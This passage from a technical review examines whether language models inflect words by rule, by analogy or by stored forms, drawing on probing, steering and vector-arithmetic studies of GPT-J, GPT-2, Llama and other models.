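Hofmann and colleagues generated 50 invented adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", for each of the four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. They gave GPT-J each adjective in twelve different prompts and compared the total log probability of the two candidate nouns. The table shows how often each program's choice matched GPT-J's.

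| Adjective ending | Rules, each word counts once | Rules, every occurrence counts | Analogy, each word counts once | Analogy, every occurrence counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

Both programs always chose "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish", so those two rows do not distinguish them. In the other two rows, the analogy program that counts every occurrence matches GPT-J best. For "pepulative", the rule program applies a rule that "-tive" takes "-ity". Most real adjectives in "-lative" support this, with 88 nouns in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness". But "pepulative" is very close to "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile while "manipulativity" occurs only 26 times, so this analogy program chooses "-ness",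 as does GPT-J.

The margins are modest, and for "-ive" analogy's lead of 2.6 points over the corresponding rule program was not statistically significant. When each word counted only once, analogy matched GPT-J less well than either version of the rules. The result therefore supports analogy only in combination with sensitivity to word frequency, and even then the predictions differed from GPT-J's choices in about three cases in ten. Some of these differences may come from tokenisation, since the two candidate nouns can have different numbers of tokens.

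### What the frequency effect rules out

GPT-J might still use analogy for the variable endings and a rule for the regular ones, as the dual-route view would predict. Hofmann and colleagues tested this on 48,995 real adjectives from the Pile. GPT-J preferred whichever noun was more common in its training text 89.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 99.9 per cent for adjectives in "-less" and 78.8 per cent for those in "-ous".

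They then selected adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile, and measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference in log probability between that noun and the alternative. They argued that if GPT-J formed nouns such as "selfishness" by rule, it should be equally confident about rare and frequent ones, because a rule does not store its results. But confidence was higher for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred ten times or fewer. This held for all ten endings and under every prompt. They concluded that GPT-J stores all these nouns and forms none of them by rule.

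The finding counts against a model that applies a rule without remembering the results, but it is weaker evidence against one that does both. Language models are trained to estimate how likely each word is, which leads them to favour frequent words, so a frequency effect is likely whether or not they apply a rule. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that three simple heuristics, including word frequency, could explain up to 98 per cent of the variance in language models' behaviour towards individual words.

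As further evidence for analogy, Hofmann and colleagues report that the proportional gain from frequency was largest for adjective endings where "-ity" and "-ness" compete most, and that the degree of competition accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in that gain. Analogy predicts this, because when similar words take different suffixes, the choice has to depend on the word's own stored form. But part of the pattern could come from measuring the gain as a percentage. Suppose high frequency adds one unit of confidence to every noun. The gain is 100 per cent if confidence starts at 1, as it might for a variable ending, but only 20 per cent if it starts at 5, as it might for a regular one. A rule plus a constant bonus for familiar words would therefore produce the same pattern.

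Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the nouns for the invented adjectives. The analogy program that counts each word once agreed best with people, matching the majority on 76 per cent of the "-ive" words and 64 per cent of the "-ous" words. GPT-J matched the majority on 63 and 50 per cent, and the later GPT-4 on only 44 and 40 per cent. The researchers think the language models did worse because they rely on how often each word occurs, whereas people generalise over the different words they know. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so the researchers asked it a direct question instead, and its scores are therefore not strictly comparable with GPT-J's.

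People rate rare words such as "precancellation" as more familiar when they can recognise the parts. Among 2,835 rare words, GPT-J did not assign higher probabilities to the 1,005 that divide into a simpler word and affixes. Applying a rule requires a stem, so this result is weak evidence against rule application. However, GPT-J could recognise a rare word's parts and still assign the word a low probability.

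The comparison with inflection is limited because "-ity" and "-ness" are near-synonyms that compete for the same adjectives, whereas English has one overwhelmingly common past-tense ending. The past tense is therefore more like "-ish" than like "-ous", and for "-ish" the test with invented words could not show whether the model used a rule or analogy. The frequency effect may well carry over to "walked" and "rotated", but the experiment did not test them.

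### Small transformers trained only to inflect

Several studies have tested small transformers trained only to inflect words. These models receive a word as sounds or letters and produce one of its forms. They get no surrounding sentence and no information about what the word means, so they can provide evidence about realisation but not about feature assignment or semantic composition. Their results also do not show what a general language model does.

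Ma and Gao trained models with a two-layer encoder for the verb and a two-layer decoder for its past tense. They tested the models on 60 regular and 20 irregular verbs that were not in the training data. When each training verb was listed once, the basic model inflected up to 99 per cent of the regular test verbs correctly but only 4 per cent of the irregular ones. Ma and Gao then repeated the irregular verbs in proportion to their real frequency, so that they made up 92 per cent of the training examples. The model's score on new irregular verbs rose to 22 per cent, but it still inflected 95.7 per cent of the new regular verbs correctly, so it had not simply extended the most frequent pattern in its training data.

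The number of different regular verbs mattered more than repetition. In another experiment, each pass through the data included 129 irregular verbs and a varying number of regular ones. Accuracy on new regular verbs was 77 per cent with 283 regular verbs in the data, 72.7 per cent with 129 and 58.7 per cent with 48. Because the models were sensitive to the number of verbs but not to repetition, Ma and Gao concluded that they had learned an abstract category of regular verbs, although imperfectly. An analogy program that counts each word once would show the same sensitivity, so the result does not require a rule. GPT-J, by contrast, responded to repetition even for its most regular endings. The models' answers for 58 invented verbs correlated only weakly with people's.

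English regular verbs give a model many similar examples to copy, but a Spanish pattern called the L-shaped morphome offers fewer clues. For example, "salir" ("to leave") has the stem "sal-" in "sales" ("you leave") but "salg-" in "salgo" ("I leave") and in every form of the present subjunctive, such as "salga". The pattern is named after the shape that the "salg-" forms make in a table. These forms have no common meaning that would explain the shared stem, and only about 7 per cent of Spanish verbs follow the pattern.

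In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2025) tested small transformers on the invented verbs from an earlier experiment with 107 Spanish speakers. In one item, the participant sees "llutes" ("you" form) and "lluso" ("I" form) and must produce the subjunctive for "you". Someone who has learned the L-shaped pattern should use the stem of "lluso". People used the expected stem in only 33 per cent of their answers. The models used it in 43 to 49 per cent, whether L-shaped verbs made up 10, 50 or 90 per cent of their training data.

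Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire the pattern from the distribution of forms alone, but their figures are less clear. On average, people preferred the regular alternative by nearly two to one. The models trained on 10 and 50 per cent L-shaped verbs had almost no preference, as would a model that picked one of the two visible stems at random. Their choices were not entirely random, since they were more likely to pick the irregular stem when a verb resembled real L-shaped verbs. This effect is evidence for analogy, but it did not appear in the human answers. Only the models trained mostly on L-shaped verbs clearly preferred the irregular stem.

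Zhang (2026), in *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, trained two kinds of small transformer on the past tense of 3,958 Japanese verbs, using five random seeds for each. Average accuracy was about 97 per cent for both, but 37 verbs, 0.9 per cent of the data, accounted for 30 per cent of one model's errors and 43 per cent of the other's. These verbs double the consonant in the past tense, so "akirekaeru" ("to be shocked") becomes "akirekaetta". The typical mistake was "akirekaeta", which follows the pattern of "taberu" ("to eat"), whose past tense is "tabeta".

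This looks like analogy with a larger group of verbs, but a learner that used rules could make the same mistake. The dictionary forms of both verbs end in "-eru", so the ending does not determine the past tense. A learner with a correct rule for each class would still have to know which class a new verb belonged to.

Zhang also removed the 37 verbs and retrained the models. Accuracy rose by 2.02 points in one model and 1.00 in the other, more than when Zhang removed every verb classed as irregular. Zhang removed the 37 verbs from the test as well, which would have raised accuracy even if the models had learned nothing differently, so the gains do not show that the rare verbs had disrupted the learning of the rest. The test contained about 400 verbs, so one point is about four verbs. Removing a different class, which contained a single verb, raised accuracy by 0.76 and 1.01 points, which suggests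 that differences of this size are mostly due to chance. In *When Irregularity Helps*, an earlier paper on the same data, Zhang (2026) reported a gain of 2.00 points for the model that gained 1.00 in the later paper.

### Invented verbs in general language models

The most direct recent attempt to apply the wug test to general language models is an informal one, Blackwell's *Rule or Rote?* (2026), the second of three self-published posts. Blackwell measured how often five open models put "-ed" on invented verbs in past-tense sentences and compared this with the rate for familiar verbs.

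| Model | Invented verbs | Familiar verbs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 54% | 100% | 46 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 53% | 96% | 43 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 62% | 100% | 38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 98% | 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76% | 100% | 24 |

Blackwell concludes that the models have a real tendency to add "-ed" but no clean rule, because a rule would treat "wug" exactly like "walk". The posts have not been peer reviewed. This one names five invented verbs ("wug", "blick", "dax", "plim" and "gorp") but does not give the number of test items or a margin of error. If it tested only those five, each would account for 20 percentage points, nearly the entire gap for Gemma-2-9B. The effect of size is also uncertain because the Pythia and Gemma families differ in their training data and tokenisers, although the gap shrinks within each family as the models grow.

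Tokenisation is a further problem, as a reader pointed out. Blackwell accepts that it explains some of the gap, but replies that the tokeniser also supplies a ready-made "ed", so a model that still fails to attach it must lack the rule. However, a ready-made ending does not help a model that has failed to put the pieces of the stem together. Blackwell proposes a model that reads single letters as a better test. Ma and Gao's transformers come close to this because they read single sounds. When trained on the full list, they inflected at least 93 per cent of unseen regular verbs. The comparison is loose, since they were trained only to inflect verbs and the test verbs were real, but it does show that a large gap is not inevitable in a transformer.

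Blackwell then examined the models' internals. In the largest model, amplifying the internal pattern that responded most cleanly to "-ed" never made it write "goed", though a random change of the same strength sometimes did. Several variations on the search for such a pattern also failed. Suppressing the pattern left the model's own past tenses intact but made it somewhat worse at interpreting past-tense forms, so the pattern seems to help the model read the ending rather than write it. Disabling components one at a time did not separate regular from irregular verbs.

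A model's failure to produce "goed" is weak evidence against a rule, because on the dual-route view the stored "went" takes precedence over the rule, however strong the rule is. To test for the rule, an experimenter would have to weaken the stored form and see whether "goed" appeared instead. Even then, a model with backup components could lose any one of them without a visible effect.

Blackwell also trained a readout to tell regular from irregular verbs using the model's internal activations. It was right only 62 per cent of the time, while Blackwell would expect 85 to 95 per cent for a clean category. Ma and Gao's small models did better when they had to label unseen verbs before inflecting them, but they had been trained on the labels. With equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs in training, one version correctly labelled 77 per cent of the regular verbs and 79 per cent of the irregular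 ones. A language model may not need the category, because it can write "went" by scoring that form higher than "goed", without marking "go" as irregular.

At the end of the post, Blackwell reports a more successful search that used gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, to find the best direction for producing "goed" instead of choosing a pattern by hand. The direction worked on 100 per cent of verbs not used in the search, although Blackwell warns that the full story is more complicated. If the result holds up, the model can attach "-ed" to irregular stems in general when an intervention makes it do so. It may not use that direction in normal operation, because an optimised direction can work through an otherwise idle pathway, as Makelov and colleagues showed. The direction might also only raise the score of the token "ed" after any word, which an experimenter could check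 by trying it on nouns.

### Why a gap does not exclude a rule

Blackwell's main inference is that a real rule would score near 100 per cent on invented verbs. This holds only if the model recognises every invented verb as a verb stem. Suppose it does so with probability r, and always adds "-ed" when it does. When it fails, it adds "-ed" by luck with probability g. Then:

accuracy = r + (1 − r)g

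With r = 0.7 and g = 0.2, accuracy is 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76, the same as Gemma-2-9B's score. The values are invented, but the example shows that an operation with no exceptions can produce a graded result when its input is unreliable. Ma and Gao described this kind of learner as a rule learner with noisy observations.

The score on familiar verbs is also a poor baseline, because part of the gap between familiar and invented verbs may come from the model's memory of the familiar ones. Invented words do not always cause trouble. GPT-J chose "-ness" for 99.7 per cent of the invented adjectives in "-ish", even though their stems were meaningless. That task was easier, however, because the adjectives ended in a familiar suffix and GPT-J only had to rank two given forms.

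Testing rare regular verbs that split into as many tokens as the invented ones would show how much of the gap comes from tokenisation. Testing the "-ing" form would also help, because it has almost no irregular competitors. If models fail on "wugging" as often as on "wugged", the difficulty probably lies in the stem rather than the past tense. Using each invented verb several times before asking for its past tense should make the stem easier to recognise. Accuracy should then approach 100 per cent for every verb if models apply a uniform rule. If they rely on analogy, accuracy should still differ between a verb like "dax" and one like "gling", which resembles "cling" and "fling", but an average over five verbs cannot show such differences.

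## What hidden states record about a word and its inflection

A rule that adds "-ed" needs a stem, and semantic composition needs a lemma to combine with a feature. If a model works in either way, its hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream at each layer) should contain both the word's identity and its inflection. Researchers check for this information by probing. They collect the hidden states for many words, label each state with a property such as tense, and train a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier also does well on states outside its training set, the states contain the property in a form that the classifier can read.

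### How a probe works and how it can mislead

The largest recent probing study of inflection is by Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, a paper that also circulated as *Echoes of BERT*. Their linear classifier gives each category a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and chooses the category with the highest score. They found the weights with ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

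W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀY

Each row of H is the hidden state for one word. The matching row of Y has a 1 for the word's category and 0 everywhere else. λ, here 0.01, keeps the weights small. Li and Subramani also trained a non-linear classifier, a small network with 64 hidden units, in case the hidden states contained information that no weighted sum could extract.

A classifier can score well on past tense even if the model does not treat past tenses alike. The hidden state for "walked" identifies the word, so the classifier can memorise that this word is a past tense. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for such memorisation in 2019. The experimenter gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same classifier on these control labels. Because the labels are random, the classifier can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is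 the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels.

### Lemma and inflection from layer to layer

Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from the early bidirectional transformer BERT-Base to Qwen2.5-7B. Their English data came from GUM, a collection of annotated texts, and contained 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives with 7,848 lemmas. They used eight inflection labels: singular and plural for nouns; base form, past and third person for verbs; and positive, comparative and superlative for adjectives.

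The table gives the linear classifier's accuracy at the start, middle and end of six of the models. The last column is the accuracy on control labels for inflection, calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy.

| Model | Numbers per hidden state | Inflection | Lemma | Control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 93.4 / 97.7 / 95.1% | 85.8 / 66.5 / 50.7% | 58.6 / 42.1 / 34.2% |
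| GPT-2 small | 768 | 93.9 / 97.1 / 90.9% | 84.0 / 67.1 / 53.0% | 59.2 / 43.0 / 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 91.3 / 95.9 / 93.0% | 84.5 / 61.0 / 59.9% | 71.4 / 37.0 / 38.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 93.6 / 96.3 / 94.8% | 94.4 / 69.4 / 72.8% | 80.5 / 39.8 / 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 91.2 / 97.4 / 96.2% | 86.4 / 79.6 / 74.9% | 87.1 / 49.2 / 46.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 94.2 / 97.4 / 95.3% | 98.0 / 86.5 / 77.2% | 92.5 / 55.8 / 46.9% |

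Inflection stays easy to read across the layers, while the lemma becomes harder to read, though not always steadily. Li and Subramani conclude that models keep inflectional features but replace some of the information about the word's identity with compact representations that help with prediction. This makes sense because the vector at "walked" in the last layers is used to predict the next word.

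The inflection scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the labels apply to only one part of speech. A classifier that could only tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart would be right for 72.7 per cent of the words if it labelled every noun "singular", every verb "base form" and every adjective "positive". The trained classifiers do clearly better than this, and in most models they recognise about 95 per cent or more of past tenses and 97 per cent or more of plurals. They are worse at superlatives, which make up only 0.5 per cent of the data. BERT-Base's linear classifier recognises 76 per cent of them, and its non-linear classifier 94 per cent.

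The control labels further weaken the evidence from the start of the model. At the start of Pythia-6.9B, the classifier got 94.2 per cent of the real labels right but also 92.5 per cent of the random ones, so nearly all of its success could be memorisation. Wider hidden states give a linear classifier more room to memorise, which would explain why the control scores at the start are higher in wider models. By the middle layers, the control score has fallen to 55.8 per cent while the real score has risen slightly, so the classifier must be using something that words with the same inflection share.

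The high control scores also imply that most of the test words appeared in the classifier's training data, because it can't predict a random label for a word it hasn't seen. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the classifier would recognise the past tense of an unfamiliar verb. Training it on some lemmas and testing it on others would do that. Training it only on regular verbs and testing it on "went" would show whether the model represents the past tense the same way when the spelling gives no clue.

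For lemmas, selectivity never exceeds 18.4 points in English. Selectivity can be low even when hidden states identify words well, because a probe that can identify a word can also learn its random label. The real labels are easier to learn only to the extent that forms of the same lemma, such as "walk" and "walked", have similar states, and the English data contained just 1.5 forms per lemma. In the Chinese data, almost every lemma had a single form, and selectivity was practically zero. In Russian, with 2.9 forms per lemma, it reached 22.2 points. Turkish is an exception, with 3.1 forms per lemma but linear selectivity that never rose above 1.4 points in the Qwen models.

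Non-linear classifiers identified the lemma more accurately than linear ones in the middle layers. At the midpoint of Qwen2.5-1.5B, they raised accuracy from 61.0 to 90.1 per cent, so some of the lexical information that seems lost is still present but not linearly decodable. However, they were also better at memorising random labels, and selectivity fell slightly, from 11.7 to 9.6 points. Across models, non-linear classifiers were rarely more selective than linear ones, which suggests that a linear classifier captures most of the systematic information in these states.

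### During training and in other languages

Li and Subramani also probed copies of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in pretraining, the initial training on text. In both models, inflection accuracy was high from the earliest copy and hardly changed. They take this as a sign that inflectional structure stabilises early. But the earliest Pythia copy had completed only one of 143,000 training steps, so it could have learned almost nothing about English. High accuracy at that point must come from the classifier memorising words that have distinct vectors.

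Selectivity is more informative here, and it rose during training in both models. For inflection, it rose while accuracy stayed level, so performance on the control labels must have fallen. Lemma accuracy also fell during training. Training seems to make the states less useful for looking up individual words while leaving inflection easy to read. One would expect this if the model were forming general categories, but also if the states came to contain more about the surrounding sentence.

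The linear classifiers got at least 91 per cent of inflection labels right in French, German, Russian and Chinese from a quarter of the way through the models, and between 83 and 97 per cent in Turkish. Chinese nouns and verbs, however, have hardly any inflection. Almost all the Chinese labels were "singular", "base form" or "positive", with only three plurals in the test data, so the classifier was identifying parts of speech.

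### How several tokens become one word

When a next-word model split a word into several tokens, Li and Subramani used the hidden state at the last token. At the start of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear classifier identified the inflection of 85.0 per cent of Russian words but the lemma of only 31.5 per cent. A Russian word's ending is usually in its last token, while much of the stem may be in earlier ones. A quarter of the way through the model, lemma accuracy had risen to 89.6 per cent, most likely because attention had by then brought information about the earlier tokens to the last one. A model trained only on Russian started with a lemma accuracy of 89.6 per cent, presumably because its vocabulary contains more whole Russian words.

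Splitting is common in English too. GPT-2's tokeniser split 42 per cent of the words in Li and Subramani's data and Qwen2.5's split 36 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for BERT's. When Li and Subramani tested analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" on the vectors that enter the first layer, whole-word vectors worked markedly better than averages of the vectors for a word's pieces. To treat a split verb as a single stem, a model therefore has to build the stem's representation in its layers.

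Researchers call this process detokenisation. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), the term dates from 2022, when researchers found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the model had received as "Libert" and "arian". In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) looked for whole words in single hidden states. They gave a model words made of several tokens, copied a hidden state from an intermediate layer into a separate run, and had the model write out what the state contained. If the model can write out all the original tokens from that one state, the state must represent the whole word.

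Earlier work placed detokenisation mostly in early to middle layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching on matched pairs of inputs to locate it more precisely. In Llama2-7B, they traced the assembly of English words to two stages within layer 1. Twelve models from eight families had the same two-stage structure, but the number of layers it took depended on how the model encodes position. It took one to five layers in models that rotate their attention vectors by a position-dependent angle (RoPE), and five to ten in models that add a learned vector for each position, such as GPT-2.

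In either case, the model combines the pieces of the word with most of its layers still to run, so splitting a word into tokens does not by itself prevent the model from applying a rule or composing meanings. The same process is less certain to work for invented verbs, because a neuron that responds to "Libert" followed by "arian" in effect stores a known word and would not help the model assemble "rick".

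Busigin and Pinter trained a probe to predict from early activations whether detokenisation has succeeded. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a successful case above a failed one, was between 0.94 and 0.97, depending on how much context the model had. If the probe also worked on invented verbs, researchers could repeat Blackwell's experiment using only the verbs that the model had successfully detokenised. This would separate failures to recognise the stem from failures to inflect it.

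### Present in the state, or used by the model

Lemma and inflection could be separately readable from hidden states whether a model applies rules, composes meanings or stores whole words. A model could represent "walk" and past tense separately so that one operation can apply to every past verb, or so that each verb's meaning can be combined with the past feature. If a model had instead memorised "walked" and "jumped" as unrelated items, the two words would still occur in similar contexts, such as after "yesterday", and that alone could give them similar vectors.

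The probes also can't settle how a model produces a form, because they are applied to the hidden state at "walked", where the input already contains the past tense. When a model writes "Yesterday she walked", it predicts the form one position earlier, at "she". A representation that helps the model process "walked" as input may play no part in that prediction, as seemed to be the case with Blackwell's pattern for "-ed".

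A probe cannot tell whether the model uses the information it finds. Steering, which adds a vector to a hidden state to push it towards a chosen category, can test this if the experimenter then observes the model's output. Li and Subramani computed their vector for category i from the average hidden state μ of each of the categories in the set C:

sᵢ = μᵢ − λ · (1 / (|C| − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ μⱼ

With λ = 1, the steering vector is the average state for, say, past tenses minus the average for the other categories. The researchers added these vectors, with λ from 1 to 100, to the states of 1,000 test words. In most models this changed the predicted category for 98 to 100 per cent of the words at every depth. The main exception was DeBERTa-v3-Large, where the effect dropped suddenly about three-quarters of the way through the model. The paper's abstract also reports weaker steering in the middle layers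 of models whose activations there vary along only a few directions, which is hard to reconcile with these uniform figures.

However, the steering vector changed the classifier's prediction, and no later layer of the model processed the altered state. Suppose the classifier scores "past" 2 points below "base form" for "walk", and the vector raises "past" by 3 points relative to "base form". The classifier then predicts "past", but only through arithmetic on its own weights. At λ = 100, the vector also consists mostly of the average of the other categories multiplied by 100, which puts the state far from any the model produces on ordinary text.

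The experiment therefore adds to the probes' results by showing that the categories occupy consistent regions of the space, since one vector per category can move almost any word across the classifier's boundary. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they did not measure the effect on the text the models generate. Work on BERT has gone further for grammatical number. Karim Lasri and colleagues found in 2022 that the model relies on linear representations of number for agreement, and that these lie in separate subspaces for nouns and verbs. The corresponding experiment for tense would add the past vector at "she" in "Every day she" and measure whether probability shifts from "walks" to "walked" and from "goes" to "went".

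## Whether inflection is a single vector or matrix operation

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between two word vectors often carries over to other pairs of words. Adding the difference between a verb and its past tense to a second verb, for instance, tends to give a vector close to the second verb's past tense. Their models had one fixed vector per word and no layers. If transformers inflect in the same way, a single vector v should turn the state s for any verb into the state o from which the model predicts the past tense:

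o = s + v

Multiplying by a matrix, o = Ws, is also a single operation, but it is more flexible because the size and direction of the change can depend on the verb. Researchers have reported evidence for both operations.

### A past-tense vector in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for inflection by vector addition in GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers (0 to 23). Their past-tense prompts gave one example and then a new verb, as in "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I". They read the model's prediction after each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream to show the word the model would write if it stopped there.

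They saw the same sequence for past tenses, capital cities and capitalised words. In the early layers, the top tokens had nothing to do with the task. Then the word in the question became the top token, and about two-thirds of the way through the model the answer abruptly replaced it. For the capital of Poland, the top token was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" at layer 19. Most of the other models they examined, up to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, showed this pattern too, although the averages include only prompts that the models answered correctly.

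The order suggests that the model first retrieves "abolish" and then converts it into "abolished", but this is weak evidence on its own. The two words probably have similar vectors, so an intermediate state could give "abolish" a high score even if the model were computing "abolished" directly. Merullo and colleagues therefore tested whether they could transplant the conversion step.

The switch to the answer usually came from the output of a feed-forward layer. The researchers took this output from a single past-tense prompt and used it to replace the feed-forward outputs in layers 18–23 while the model read text that didn't indicate tense. The text repeated three random words and a verb, such as "table mug free walk table mug free walk table mug free", so that the model would predict "walk" next. The main list had 1,567 verbs, and a separate set had 128 irregular ones.

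The vector raised the correct past tense from about 7th to 3rd among the model's predictions for regular verbs and from about 6th to 3rd for irregular ones. These ranks are harmonic means, which give the most weight to words near the top. The past tense became the top prediction in only 7.8 per cent of cases, compared with 21.3 per cent for capital cities and 53.5 per cent for capitalised words. For about a fifth of the verbs, the vector had no real effect.

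A simple calculation shows how one vector can promote both "walked" and "went". Leaving aside the attention heads in the last six layers and the final rescaling, the score of a token t is

score(t) = uₜ · x + k(uₜ · v)

where x is the state before the insertion, v is the inserted vector and k is the number of layers that receive it. The second term is the same whichever verb the model has read, so anything specific to the verb has to come from x. Suppose that after repeated "go" the scores are 10 for "go", 7 for "went" and 3 for "walked", and that the vector adds 4 to every past-tense form. "Went" then wins with 11, ahead of "go" with 10 and "walked" with 7. If the vector adds only 2, "went" gets closer to the top but "go" still wins.

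This operation can't be the string rule "add -ed", which would promote "goed", but it resembles a rule in that it is the same for all verbs. The similar gains for regular and irregular verbs are also evidence against the dual-route idea that "went" needs a separate route, at least at this step. The result fits semantic composition in the sense of combining a lemma with a feature. However, the model stores a separate vector for "went" in its vocabulary, and the experiment does not separate the meaning of "go" from its identity as a word.

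Merullo and colleagues removed every verb whose present and past forms begin with the same token. This excluded verbs whose past tense the tokeniser splits into the stem and "ed", the cases in which a model most literally adds an ending to a stem. The direction that Blackwell found for producing "goed" may belong to a different process that handles the excluded verbs.

The vector had weaker effects in GPT-J. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may solve the task in a less general way, or that they had not found the right layers. Results for noun plurals in GPT2-Medium were mostly negative, because the singular only sometimes became the top prediction before the plural did. This is surprising if the mechanism handles inflection in general, since English plurals have fewer exceptions than past tenses.

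### Function vectors

A vector could also act earlier, by setting the task and leaving later layers to carry it out. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found vectors that seem to do this and called them function vectors. They gave GPT-J prompts with ten pairs of words, such as "walk" and "walked", followed by a new verb, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token over 100 such prompts. Next they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrate the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. They kept the ten heads that did most to restore the right answer across 18 tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

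v(task) = Σ āₕ(task), over the ten heads h

The same ten heads supply the vector for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. Todd and colleagues then added the vector at about a third of the model's depth (layer 9 in GPT-J) while the model processed a prompt without examples. The table shows how often the model produced the right form.

| Model and prompt | Past tense | Plural |
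|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, the word alone | 19.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-J, "The word 'x', means" | 49.3% | 82.9% |
| GPT-J, "When I think of x, I usually" | 16.1% | 36.0% |
| GPT-J, last word of a list | 18% | 28% |
| Llama 2 13B, last word of a list | 22% | 43% |
| Llama 2 70B, last word of a list | 93% | 69% |

In the two sentence prompts, GPT-J without the vector produced the right form less than 1 per cent of the time, so the vector carries some information about the task. It doesn't carry all of it, because the three models got 89 to 98 per cent of the list items right when given ten examples instead of a vector. The past tense also had the lowest score of the six main tasks when GPT-J saw the word alone. This may be partly because of how the vector was added, since the score improved when Todd and colleagues added each head's output at its own layer instead of adding the sum at layer 9.

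For the list tasks, researchers also built a vector for "put the last word in the past tense" by taking the vector for copying the last word, adding the one for putting the first word in the past tense, and subtracting the one for copying the first word. In Llama 2 70B, vectors combined this way worked as well as those extracted directly, scoring 94 per cent on past tenses and 69 per cent on plurals. The model therefore seems to represent which word to use separately from how to inflect it.

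Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors trigger some computation in the layers that follow, rather than simply shifting one word to another. A simple shift would stay in the residual stream and work wherever the experimenter added it, but Todd and colleagues' vectors had almost no effect in late layers, where Merullo and colleagues' vector worked best.

The past-tense vector directly promoted the words "received", "changed" and "killed", and the plural vector promoted "cards", "stocks" and "helmets". Replacing these vectors with new ones that promoted the whole vocabulary in almost exactly the same proportions reduced accuracy from 19.7 to 6.8 per cent for past tenses and from 47.0 to 27.4 per cent for plurals. Raising the scores of past-tense words in general therefore explains only part of the effect.

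Adding a single vector can't turn words into their opposites, because the vector that takes "big" to "small" would also have to take "small" to "big", which is possible only if the vector is zero. This argument does not apply to ordinary inflection such as the past tense, which only has to turn the present into the past, so a single vector could still produce it.

A function vector seems closer to feature assignment than to realisation. It makes the model produce a past tense, but later layers still have to turn "go" into "went", which they could do by rule, by composition or from memory.

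*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports much higher scores with a simpler method. Nadaf took a model's average state on prompts with examples, subtracted its average state on prompts without them, and added the resulting vector to new prompts. Across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the vectors gave 82 to 98 per cent accuracy on past tenses and 85 to 100 per cent on plurals. They worked best in layers 2–8, about 20 layers before the answers became readable with the logit lens. Unlike the vectors of Todd and colleagues, they promoted no coherent set of words, even when accuracy exceeded 90 per cent. Nadaf concludes that they encode instructions for a computation rather than the answers.

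The high scores are weaker evidence about tense than they appear. All of Nadaf's past-tense prompts contained words such as "past tense", so the vector may mainly have helped the model answer in the right format. Nadaf also reports the best result across all layers and strengths, and the vectors worked best on tasks that a model could do without them. The sentence prompts in the table above are a stricter test because they don't mention tense.

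It is also unclear whether such vectors encode meaning or spelling. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used two kinds of attention head in Llama-2-7b, one that copies word meanings and one that copies literal tokens, to pick out different parts of the hidden states. Arithmetic such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time in the part that carries meaning, compared with 47 per cent in the raw states. But "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gave "dancing" in the part that carries surface form, which suggests that the model represents "-ing" partly as spelling. Because "-ing" is regular, its spelling and grammar nearly always occur together, so a test with irregular verbs, such as "went" minus "go" plus "take", would be better.

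### Approximating the model with a matrix

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested the matrix version using a method that Evan Hernandez and colleagues had introduced in 2023 for factual relations. Suppose a prompt asks for the plural of "society". Let s be the state at "society" in a middle layer, and o the final state from which the model predicts "societies". The layers in between compute some complicated function, o = F(s). Close to one example word s₁, a smooth function is nearly straight:

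F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + W(s − s₁) = Ws + b, with b = F(s₁) − Ws₁

W is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in o changes with the j-th number in s. GPT-J has 4,096 numbers per state, so W has more than 16 million entries. Xia and Kalita averaged W and b over eight example words and applied the result to other words. They multiplied Ws by 7 because the model's rescaling steps otherwise leave Ws too small compared with b.

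The approximation should hold near each example but may not hold for distant words. If a single W and b reproduce the model's answers for a set of nouns, the model's function must be close to linear across that set.

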